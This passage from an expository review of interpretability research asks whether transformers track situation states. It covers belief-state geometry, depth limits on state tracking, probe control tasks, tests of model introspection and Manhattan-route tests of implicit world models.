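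This is the main step behind a 2001 result by Shalizi and Crutchfield, which Shai and colleagues apply to recurrent networks. A recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must keep in its internal state everything from the past that helps to predict the future. In the example, seven beliefs are reachable from the start, so the network needs at least seven internal states, or three bits. The network might encode this information in a complicated way, so the theorem does not guarantee that a simple probe could read the belief.

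The argument doesn't carry over to a transformer, because the earlier tokens remain in its context. It can treat "1 0" and "1 0 1" alike at one position and still use those tokens to tell them apart at the next. Shai and colleagues say the implication for such networks is "much less obvious".

The difference is easiest to see in two agents with identical behaviour. One has a bounded memory *m*, which it updates with each token *x* and uses to choose its output:

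*m*ₜ = u(*m*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), outputₜ = r(*m*ₜ)

The other has the whole record and no other memory. It starts again from the first token each time:

outputₜ = F(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ)

F can be the same function from histories to outputs that the first agent computes. A theorem whose only premise is about that function, such as the one by Richens and colleagues, then applies to both agents or to neither, so it can't show that an agent keeps a running state. Proving that requires a further premise limiting what the agent can consult or how much it can compute.

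A reader of Ann's story who sees each sentence once and cannot go back must remember, after the second sentence, that the key is in the blue box, or something equivalent. A reader who keeps the page can remember nothing and work through all three sentences when asked. The second reader must still arrive at "green" to answer, so success implies that the system works out the location when it answers, but not that it already represented the location when the story ended. Whether a transformer has enough layers to work through the story again each time it is asked is a separate question.

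### The predicted geometry in a transformer

Theory doesn't settle the question for transformers, so Shai and colleagues trained small ones on processes for which they could calculate what an observer should believe about the hidden state. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states. Each is most likely to produce a different token but sometimes produces the others, so an observer never becomes certain of the state. A belief assigns a probability to each state, and can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points for all possible histories of Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

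Shai and colleagues recorded the activations after the last layer, each a vector of 64 numbers, and fitted a linear map from them to the correct beliefs. The result closely matched the fractal. The match was nearly as good when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, and it improved during training. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong history, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the original fit did not come from the flexibility of the method.

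A second process bears more directly on whether a transformer waits to work out distinctions until it needs them. The process generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction, but the trained network still distinguished them. Distances between its representations of beliefs matched the distances between the correct beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network was evidently working out distinctions before it needed them, which a strict look-up view would not predict. However, the full geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all layers, which also gave the linear map more inputs.

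These networks learned processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Beliefs about ordinary language would have more dimensions than a language model's activation vectors, so the model could hold them only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use the geometry. They also cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the second process optimally without representing the beliefs linearly. Optimal prediction therefore does not require a linearly readable belief, even where training tends to produce one.

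In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer arrives at the beliefs. The formula for η′ updates the previous belief token by token, but attention processes all earlier tokens at once. They found that attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token, with smaller corrections for more distant tokens. In one of the networks, a token's influence falls by 45 per cent with each step, leaving about 17 per cent after three steps.

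Separate corrections can count the same evidence twice. In the 0, 1, random process, after "1 0", each of the two tokens on its own implies that the process is not in S_R. Each correction therefore subtracts the full 1/3 that S_R had at the start, and adding both to the starting probabilities gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) instead of the correct (1/2, 1/2, 0). Piotrowski and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in the Mess3 family, the only one they studied. The activations after attention form an incorrect fractal, which the feed-forward network then transforms into the correct one.

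Another constraint is that attention weights cannot be negative. For some versions of Mess3, a token's influence should alternate between positive and negative as the token gets further back in the sequence. Networks with one attention head learned these versions poorly. In networks with two heads, one head supplied the positive contributions and the other supplied the negative ones, as the theory predicted.

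A single layer of attention cannot read the belief at the previous position, so these networks compute the belief at each position from the earlier tokens. Deeper networks could pass partial results along. But a probe that finds an accurate belief at every position does not show that the network carries the belief forward, because the probe would find the same thing if the network recomputed it each time.

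### Beliefs that an observer attributes

The theorems so far place the model in the system's behaviour or its internal states. Many simple artificial creatures, however, perform tasks with no apparent model. Starting from such cases, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs need not correspond to any separate part of the system.

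Their agent has internal states, a rule that gives its action in each state, and a rule that changes the state when a sensor signal arrives. The environment has its own states and responds to the agent's actions. Time moves in steps and nothing is random, but the agent may see only part of its environment. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

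A thermostat with invented numbers shows what follows. The heater is on or off, and the room warms or cools by one degree per step. The sensor gives a signal only at 22 degrees, which switches the heater off, and at 18, which switches it on. If the observer wants the room to stay between 18 and 22, this set of combinations works:

| State of the heater | Room temperatures in the set | Belief the observer attributes |
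|---|---|---|
| on | 18, 19, 20, 21 | "it is between 18 and 21" |
| off | 19, 20, 21, 22 | "it is between 19 and 22" |

The belief attributed to each agent state is the list of environment states that the set pairs with it. The main step of the proof shows that these beliefs change consistently. While the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees. One step of heating shifts that range to 19 to 22. If the sensor then signals 22, the heater goes off, and the new belief, 19 to 22, includes the true temperature. This belief is less precise than it could be, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget. In general, the agent succeeds, in that the combinations never leave the set, exactly when its attributed beliefs never rule out anything that its previous belief, action and sensor signal leave possible.

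Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop that keeps a door open has one internal state, so it has one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and depend on what happened earlier. They conclude that their theorem gives engineers no reason to follow Conant and Ashby's recommendation to start by building a model. The theorem also gives interpreters no reason to expect a separate record inside the system. The patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but the observer chooses the goal, the set of combinations and the boundary between agent and environment.

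If we count only a transformer's network, with its fixed weights, as the agent, no change in it lasts from one token to the next, and it is much like the doorstop. If the agent also includes the context, its state changes with every sentence, and an observer could attribute to it a belief about Ann's key that changes from red to blue to green, even if the network works out the location only when a question arrives.

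## What must be computed and cannot be looked up

A page can contain every fact needed to work out where Ann's key is without containing the answer. A reader who keeps the page can work it out at any time, so a running account seems unnecessary, but working out the answer can take many steps in a fixed order.

Suppose the red box holds a key, the blue box a coin and the green box a ring, and Bob then makes three swaps:

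| Event | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | key | coin | ring |
| Bob swaps red and blue | coin | key | ring |
| Bob swaps blue and green | coin | ring | key |
| Bob swaps red and blue | ring | coin | key |

The key ends up in the green box, though again no sentence contains that fact. The order of the swaps also matters. If Bob makes both red-blue swaps first, they cancel out and the key stays in the red box.

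Look-ups can still find it, but they have to form a chain, because each search depends on the result of the previous one. To learn what the green box holds, we first find the last swap that involved green, which was with blue. We then know to look for the last earlier swap that involved blue, which was with red. No earlier swap involved red, so the green box now holds whatever the red box held at the start. The lookback mechanism in the restaurant stories needed two or three linked look-ups. Tracing a box through a hundred random swaps among three boxes would take about 67, because each swap has a two-in-three chance of involving the box being traced.

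### How depth runs out

A transformer can carry out such a chain only in successive layers. Mozer and colleagues argue that whenever each state depends on the previous state and the latest event, so that sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), the network must compute sₜ in a deeper layer than sₜ₋₁. If each update took two layers (an invented figure), an 80-layer network would run out of layers after 40 swaps. Later tokens don't help, because each of them passes through the same 80 layers.

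Looped transformers, a newer type of design, gain depth by running a block of layers several times, but Mozer and colleagues point out that the state still moves upwards with every update. A network that feeds deep results back into its shallow layers at the next token would avoid the limit but could no longer train on all positions of a text at once.

The depth problem matters long before the last layer, because if a location first appears in layer 40, the first 40 layers at later positions cannot use it.

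The limit applies to chains of dependent updates, not to the number of events. Mozer and colleagues note that a transformer can store the state in separate parts and update each independently. If Ann keeps moving a key while Carol keeps moving a ring, the network can update the locations of both objects in the same layers.

### Updates that collapse into one step

Mozer and colleagues also explain why transformers do so well despite this limit. A long series of updates is sometimes equivalent to a single, simpler function of the whole history:

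sₜ = f(… f(f(s₀, x₁), x₂) …, xₜ) = g(s₀, x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

If a few layers can compute g, the network doesn't have to compute the states in between. When Ann moves the key from one named box to another, its final location depends only on her last move, which attention can find. When people flip a light switch, whether it ends up in its starting position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even.

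Swaps among three boxes collapse too, which is less obvious. Number the boxes 0 (red), 1 (blue) and 2 (green), and do all arithmetic modulo 3, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 3. Let *s* be the sum of the numbers of the two boxes that Bob swaps. The swap moves an object from box *x* to box *s* − *x*. For red and blue, *s* is 1, so box 0 becomes 1 and box 1 becomes 0, while green stays where it is, because 1 − 2 = −1, which is 2 modulo 3. After *n* swaps, an object that started in box *x*₀ is in box

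*x*ₙ = *s*ₙ − *s*ₙ₋₁ + *s*ₙ₋₂ − … ± *x*₀ (mod 3)

Bob's swaps have sums 1, 3 and 1. The key started in box 0, so it ends in box 1 − 3 + 1 − 0 = −1, which is box 2, the green one. With the two red-blue swaps first, the formula gives 3 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 3, which is box 0. The order matters only because it determines the sign of each swap's sum, and that sign depends on how far the swap is from the end, not on where the key was at the time. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) describe a similar method for all rearrangements of three objects, which needs only an odd-or-even count and a count modulo 3. A circuit of fixed depth can compute both counts for a sequence of any length.

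*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by the kinds of updates they contain. It relies on a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows that any finite system of updates can be broken into simple components.

| Kind of update | In a program | In a story about boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | The key is in the red box, and nobody moves it |
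| Replaced by a stated value | x = 2 | Ann moves the key to the blue box |
| Changed from its own old value | x = x + 5 | Ann moves the key to the next box along |
| Taken from another variable | x = y | Bob swaps the contents of two boxes |

The paper proves that an idealised transformer of fixed depth can handle the first three kinds at any length. In this idealisation, a head attends equally to all the positions that best match its query, and numbers become slightly more precise as the text gets longer. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, the same transformer cannot handle the fourth kind in general, although swaps among three or four boxes are simple enough for it to handle. If numbers have fixed precision, one version of the theory guarantees only that a transformer can handle the first kind.

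Five is the smallest number of objects whose rearrangements form a non-solvable group. Tracking these rearrangements is also a good test of state tracking in general, because David Barrington proved in 1986 that many other problems, such as evaluating logical formulas, can be converted into this one.

### Combining updates in groups

Even with five boxes, a network does not need a layer for every swap, because it can combine two swaps into one rule without knowing what is in the boxes. Swapping red with blue and then blue with green sends the red box's contents to green, the blue box's to red and the green box's to blue. One layer could combine the first swap with the second and the third with the fourth, and the next layer could combine the two resulting rules. Eight swaps take three rounds of this, and 1,024 take ten.

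Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, used this idea to prove that a transformer with

4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5

layers can track any system with a fixed, finite number of states over *n* tokens, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.) Under the same conjecture as before, no fixed depth is enough for every length. Making the layers wider is a poor substitute, because the width would have to grow faster than any power of *n*.

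The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist. Mozer and colleagues object that it does not establish that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal did test this, however, by training networks of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, with the correct running result at every step. For each depth they took the best network and recorded the longest sequence on which it was still at least 95 per cent accurate. The results fitted

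depth = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8

According to this line, a 6-layer network can handle about 23 moves and a 24-layer network about 310, and doubling the number of moves requires about five more layers. Doubling the width of a 6-layer network added only about seven moves. Training can therefore find a solution of roughly the predicted depth, at least with a huge number of examples of exactly this task.

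*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports less encouraging results. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates, did not fully learn the fourth kind even at those lengths. They did well on the first two kinds at the trained lengths but worse on longer sequences, although the idealised transformer can solve both at any length except with the coarsest arithmetic. Networks using Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, handled the first three kinds perfectly up to 64,000 updates. These results probably differ from Merrill and Sabharwal's partly because their networks received the right answer after every move, whereas the networks here received only the final state of each sequence.

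The same paper tested the commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on the first two kinds, but fell to chance on the other two when the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, even though models of this type can write out intermediate steps. Such long series of swaps are rare in stories, but less rare in computer programs. The researchers took Python functions from a code-reading benchmark and counted the steps at which changing a variable could affect the final output. In many functions, very few steps could affect it, but in many others nearly all could, as in the harder tasks.

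### Which method a network learns

Li, Guo and Andreas trained transformers to track the order of objects as they were rearranged, then looked inside the networks to find how they did it. They generated a million sequences of 100 moves, some with three objects and some with five, and used 90 per cent for training. After every move, the network had to give the current order. Most of the networks started as Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text.

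Four methods were considered for computing the result of a sequence of moves. A sequential network would add one move per layer, and a parallel one would compute the whole result in a fixed number of layers. An associative network would combine moves in groups that double in size. A parity-associative network would first find the parity of the result, which is whether the rearrangement takes an odd or an even number of swaps, and then work out the rest by grouping. Parity is easy to compute for a whole sequence because it depends only on the number of odd moves, and knowing it rules out half the possible orders (3 of 6 for three objects, 60 of 120 for five).

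To distinguish the methods, Li, Guo and Andreas used two tests. In the first, they trained linear probes at each layer to read the current order and its parity. The second was prefix patching, a form of activation patching that uses two sequences that differ only in their first move and so end in different orders. At one layer, the experimenters replace one sequence's activations, from the first position up to a chosen point, with the other's. If the answer changes to that of the other sequence, the information about the first move was still in the replaced stretch. If it doesn't change, that information had already moved on to later positions. Each method predicts a different pattern:

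| Method | Positions where a probe can read the order | Spread of information about the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one more with each layer | one position further with each layer |
| Parallel | all of them after a few layers | to the end within a few layers |
| Associative | about twice as many with each layer | about twice as far with each layer |
| Parity-associative | about twice as many with each layer, but parity everywhere early on | parity to the end early on, the rest about twice as far with each layer |

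At layer 6, for example, a probe should succeed on roughly the first 6 positions of a sequential network, but on the first 64 of an associative one.

The trained networks consistently matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, for both three and five objects. Some networks learned different methods even though they differed only in the order of their training examples. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of the sequential or the fully parallel method. It is striking that the parallel method didn't appear for three objects, because a fixed-depth method exists in that case. Some networks learned the half of it that uses parity, but none seems to have learned the rest.

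Attention patterns supported the distinction. In parity-associative networks, some heads in the early layers attended mainly to the odd moves. The head with the clearest pattern did this at about 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative networks did it at more than about 6 per cent.

Networks of both types were almost perfect on sequences up to roughly the length they were trained on, then abruptly got worse. The associative ones could generally handle longer sequences. In parity-associative networks, the parity of the answer was still correct at lengths where the full order was wrong, which suggests that the grouping failed first.

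The method a network learned depended more on where its training started than on its size. Pythia models pretrained on text tended to learn the associative method, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity-associative one. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Training a network first to predict only parity pushed it towards the parity-associative method.

The middle layers of an associative network hold rules such as "whatever was in red is now in green". These rules describe changes rather than the present situation, so a probe for the current order would miss them. Each position holds the current order only after enough layers. These results fit neither of the simplest views of how transformers work, that they fetch the answer from the text or that they carry a situation state from one move to the next. The networks had to output the order after every move,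 so the results do not show that language models compute such states spontaneously. Li, Guo and Andreas also leave open whether models use the same methods for stories, and they treat the patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for each method.

### Results that arrive too late

Even a chain of two steps can fail if the second step starts before the first is finished. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, studied this with ambiguous words such as "bank". In one of their texts, the narrator is holding a fishing rod and sees a bank. The model must answer two questions, whether the bank is a geographical feature and whether it is a financial institution. Lepori and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. They made the task harder by inserting up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.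 Similar texts announced that a country's capital had a new name or revealed the gender of someone in a given profession.

The unrelated sentences sharply reduced the accuracy of Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model with about nine billion parameters. Lepori and colleagues explain this as a race between two processes. One uses the fishing rod to settle the meaning of "bank", while the other uses "bank" to answer the question. The second process may read the activation at "bank" before the first has settled the word's meaning.

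Several tests support this account. Attention from the question to "bank" was strongest in the middle layers, and by about layer 20, halfway through the network, the activation at the end of the question indicated which answer the model would give. Blocking attention to the fishing rod sentence lowered accuracy, and blocking attention to the unrelated sentences raised it, but only in the first half of the layers. The researchers also copied the activation at "bank" into a prompt where the model had to describe a word. The descriptions showed that the right meaning emerged in later layers when the original prompt included unrelated sentences, and in some failures never emerged.

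The most direct test copied the activation at "bank" from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same run. This raised accuracy on all three kinds of text, even when the researchers held the copied activation constant through the layers in between, so extra processing does not explain the gain. They tried many combinations of layers and counted a pair of questions as correct if any combination worked, which makes the gains look larger than a practical method could achieve. However, adding random noise helped much less, even with many attempts.

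The situation in these texts never changes, and the words "fishing rod" remain available to every later position. When processing the question, the model could in principle use those words directly, but when it fails, it seems to depend on an activation at "bank" that isn't ready yet. Looking back at earlier text is of limited use if the network has too few layers left to interpret what it finds. Mozer and colleagues report that newer and more powerful models make this mistake much less often, but they regard it as a sign of an architectural limit.

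### A number that nobody wrote down

In all these examples the text determines the answer, even if finding it takes many steps. This is not true of a game in which one player thinks of a number between 1 and 100 and replies "higher" or "lower" to each guess. Mozer and colleagues show a conversation in which Gemini 3, in its fast mode, had to choose the number. It replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, although no number is both below 41 and above 70.

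The lack of a stored number does not explain this mistake. A player with no number in mind can stay consistent by checking the earlier replies for only two things, the highest guess that received "higher" and the lowest that received "lower". These are a maximum and a minimum over the whole history, so they can be computed in one step instead of updated after each guess.

A transformer cannot draw a number at random and keep it secret. Its computation contains no randomness, and chance normally enters only when the system samples the next token, which then becomes part of the text. The network could compute a number from the opening words by a fixed rule, and later positions could read it from the key-value cache, but ordinary training does little to encourage this. When someone in a training text thinks of a number, the preceding words don't reveal which one, so the best prediction spreads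 the probability over every number that fits.

One could test whether a model has chosen a hidden number by making a hundred copies of the conversation at the same point and asking about a different number from 1 to 100 in each. A model that had chosen a number would say yes in exactly one copy, while one that only kept its replies consistent could say yes in several or none. Mozer and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Baldelli and colleagues as a formal treatment of standard models' failure to keep a consistent hidden state over several exchanges.

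If the model wrote the number down, it could re-read it, but it would still have to use the number when answering. In another conversation from Mozer and colleagues, Gemini 3 in its reasoning mode wrote that it had chosen 42 and correctly replied "lower" to a guess of 60. The user then guessed 42, and the model replied "lower" again, although the number was in its context. These are single conversations, and developers may have trained other models to avoid this failure.

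## What probes, interventions and behaviour can show

A model that has written down 42 and still replies "lower" to a guess of 42 has the information it needs but doesn't use it. The same can happen with information in a network's activations, which makes it hard to establish that a network has a situation state. Suppose a model correctly answers "green" when asked about Ann's key. It may have computed the key's location by the end of the story, kept the result and used it to answer. It may have computed the location in a form that a probe can read, but answered without using it. Or it may not have computed the location until it received the question. Researchers need evidence beyond the answer itself to tell these cases apart.

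### When the probe does the work

A probe that predicts the key's location may be reading a result the network has computed, or it may have learned to work out the location itself from other information in the activations. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, while Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), compared them to craftspeople, because a probe's success depends on what it can learn as well as on the activations it is given.

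A control task measures that skill. Suppose a probe has to label each word in a text with its part of speech. It could do well by memorising that "walk" is a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, even if the activations contained nothing about the word's role in the sentence. For the control task, researchers assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might count as an adverb wherever it appears, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The language model has no reason to represent the random labels, so a probe that predicts them has presumably memorised them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

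selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate at labelling parts of speech as probes with hidden layers, and more selective.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. Other tests in the paper, however, suggested that the method learned very little by itself. The control task's labels are random, but they still depend on the words they are attached to. Activations contain a lot of information about words, so the activations may help with the control task too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes only that low selectivity does not show where a probe's success comes from.

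A control task for the key could use the nine stories in which Ann moves the key to one of three boxes and Bob then swaps two of the boxes. The researcher would assign a random box to each combination of move and swap, keep that assignment fixed however the story is worded, and train a second probe to predict it. If linear probes do well on the true locations and badly on several random assignments, the activations contain something specific to the true location. If they do equally well on both, the activations may only distinguish the nine cases, with the probe learning which box goes with each case.

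The control also has to preserve any shortcuts in the data that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work in a patching experiment. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early an activation comes. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. In the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

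Li and colleagues suggest another control for comparing a probe on the activations with a probe on the text. The comparison is unfair if an activation has many more numbers than the text's own encoding, because the probe on the activations then has more inputs to use. A researcher can correct for this by using a random function to turn the text into vectors as long as the activations. If a probe fails on these vectors but succeeds on the activations, the network has probably done some of the computation needed to get the probed information from the text.

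### Asking the model, and probing its input

Instead of using a probe, a researcher could ask the model whether it had worked out the key's location before the question came, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives reasons to distrust such reports. The paper re-examines a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who chose a direction in a model's activations and split sentences about everyday actions, some of them unethical, into two groups by how far their activations lay along it. The model saw some sentences with their group labels and then had to label a new one. Models did this better than chance, and Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that models can monitor their own activations.

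However, the groups also reflected the content of the sentences. One version of the experiment used the direction along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe on the average of each sentence's word vectors before the first layer, when information from different words had not yet been combined. The probe was typically at least as accurate as the language model. In another version, the direction came from a classifier for unethical actions. When Singh and colleagues shuffled that classifier's training labels, the new direction was still a definite property of the activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy then fell close to what they would have scored by always naming the larger group.

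They found a similar problem in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. A model had to report how strongly its activations favoured a fact from its training, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. With three possible answers, Gemma 3-27B was right 48 per cent of the time. A linear probe that received only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57 per cent of the time.

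Singh and colleagues also examined a test by Lindsey, in which an experimenter adds a vector for some concept to a model's activations and asks whether the model detects an injected thought. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B often reported tampering with its activations in these trials too. Given a choice between prompt tampering, activation tampering and no tampering, it did little better than guessing. They could not repeat the test on the Claude model that Lindsey had studied.

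These results show that a model could have passed the original tests without access to its activations, but they don't settle whether models have any such access. Comparing a probe on the activations with one on the input is informative only if both probes are equally simple, because a powerful enough classifier could predict any activation from the input.

### A map that models struggle to use

A probe can pass all these controls even if the information it decodes has no effect on the model's answer. Li and colleagues imagine an activation with two parts. The first contains a world model, but the rest of the network uses only the second. They add that a linear probe on a high-dimensional vector could easily find a simple fact about the world that the network never uses.

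*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation inert in a given context if it plays no causal role in the model's response to that context, and deployable if it does. The experiments test whether models can use a structure they could only have learned from the context. The researchers place 16 unrelated words at random on a four-by-four grid, then take a random walk around it, writing down the word at each step. The model receives this sequence but never sees the grid. Other versions use a five-by-five grid, or lines of 16 or 25 words. For the lines, the model reads randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring words instead of a walk.

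As the sequence gets longer, the activations for neighbouring words become more alike, as Park and colleagues had found in 2025. To measure this, Lepori and colleagues add up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words and divide by the sum for all pairs. If three words in a line had the one-number activations 0, 1 and 2, the result would be (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.33. If the activations were 0, 2 and 1, it would be (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 1), or 0.83. A low value means the activations are arranged somewhat like a map. Lepori and colleagues tested four open models: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. All four generally formed such maps, though some maps later deteriorated.

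The first task was to name a word that could come next in the walk. The models did this reliably when the walk was the start of their own reply, but poorly when it was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and their answer. The maps were about equally good in both cases, and longer walks didn't help.

The second task, adaptive world modelling, gives the model a walk followed by up to ten pairs of words. In every pair, the second word has the same position relative to the first, such as two squares below it. The model then has to complete a new pair. On the four-by-four grid, the open models were right about 40 per cent of the time with both a one-step and a two-step rule. A model could score 33 per cent on the one-step rule by picking any word seen next to the given one. That shortcut never works for the two-step rule, so the two-step score is better evidence that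 the models made some use of the grid.

When the prompt listed the words with their coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models got more than 75 per cent right on the smaller grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues also compared the activations for the same words in the walk and in the example pairs. The activations in the pairs reflected the grid less well, so much of the map was missing where the model had to use it. Performance remained poor when the prompt included completed versions of the task.

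The failures are good evidence that a network can encode a structure without being able to use it for a new purpose. It is less clear whether the models used the map even when they succeeded. A model can continue a walk just by looking up which words appeared next to the current one earlier, and induction heads can do at least part of that. The activations for neighbouring words might also have become similar only because attention mixes information from the previous word into the current one. Editing the map and checking whether the predicted next word changes would help show whether the models used it.

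Lepori and colleagues also tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Many of them did much better than the open models, and some had moderate success with the one-step and two-step rules on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models rarely failed when the prompt listed the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though the grading did not check whether they had placed the words correctly.

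Written reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens often lowered its scores, but turning off written reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised its scores substantially, especially when the model had to name a possible next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its activations instead of faulty written reasoning. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

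### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Researchers can also test for a world model without examining activations, by checking whether a network's outputs are consistent with a single model of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the paper's definition, a network has recovered such a world if, after any valid sequence, it assigns more than a negligible probability to exactly the continuations the rules allow.

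A test that checks only the next token is too easy to pass. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that chose columns at random would have no information about the board, but its moves would be legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Their compression test checks that if two sequences lead to the same state, the network allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test checks that if two sequences lead to different states, the network identifies the continuations that are valid after only one of them.

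The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence began with the origin and the destination. All scores in the table are percentages, and the last column gives the share of real differences between states that the transformer found.

| Routes used in training | Next turn is legal | Probe reads the current intersection | Compression | Distinction |
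|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

A linear probe nearly always identified the ride's current location. If the networks had chosen turns using only the current intersection and the destination, two routes to the same intersection would have led to the same choices. With both kinds of shortest route, the choices matched in at most a tenth of cases, so they must also have depended on how the ride reached the intersection.

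Some of the low distinction scores may reflect what the networks learned to do rather than a faulty map. Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as allowed only if the network gave it a probability above 1 per cent, and a network trained on shortest routes is likely to give less than that to a legal turn off the shortest route. This doesn't explain the compression scores, because the shortest route onward from an intersection does not depend on how the driver reached it.

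Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It included streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors could not explain the strange streets.

Detours showed why this matters in practice. The network trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99 per cent of the time without detours, but only 6 per cent of the time when the experimenters replaced about one turn in ten with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. At the same rate of detours, the network trained on random walks still produced a valid route every time, and it produced one 51 per cent of the time when they replaced three turns in four. In Othello, a network trained on random games did well on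 the compression and distinction tests, but one trained on championship games treated most pairs of openings that led to the same board as if they led to different boards.

In the example of the key, a compression test would compare two stories in which different moves leave the same things in every box, and check whether the model gives the same answers for both after any further swaps are added to each. A model that uses only a stored record of the boxes' contents must pass, but so will a model that works through the whole text each time without making mistakes. Failure is therefore evidence against a single stored state that determines the answer, but passing doesn't show that the model has such a state.

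### From orbits to forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) apply a stricter standard. A network counts as having a world model only if it tends to generalise in accordance with that model when it learns a new task from a small dataset. They illustrate this with the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict the planets' paths from geometric patterns. Newton's laws explained those patterns, and scientists could also use them to calculate other quantities, such as forces.

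Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's motion depends on masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that organised its data by these quantities should easily learn any simple function of them.

The force between a planet and the sun is such a quantity, as it is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. After further training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula matching its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples,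 including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they repeated the procedure with a predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law each time. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the network's failure as still unclear and investigates it.

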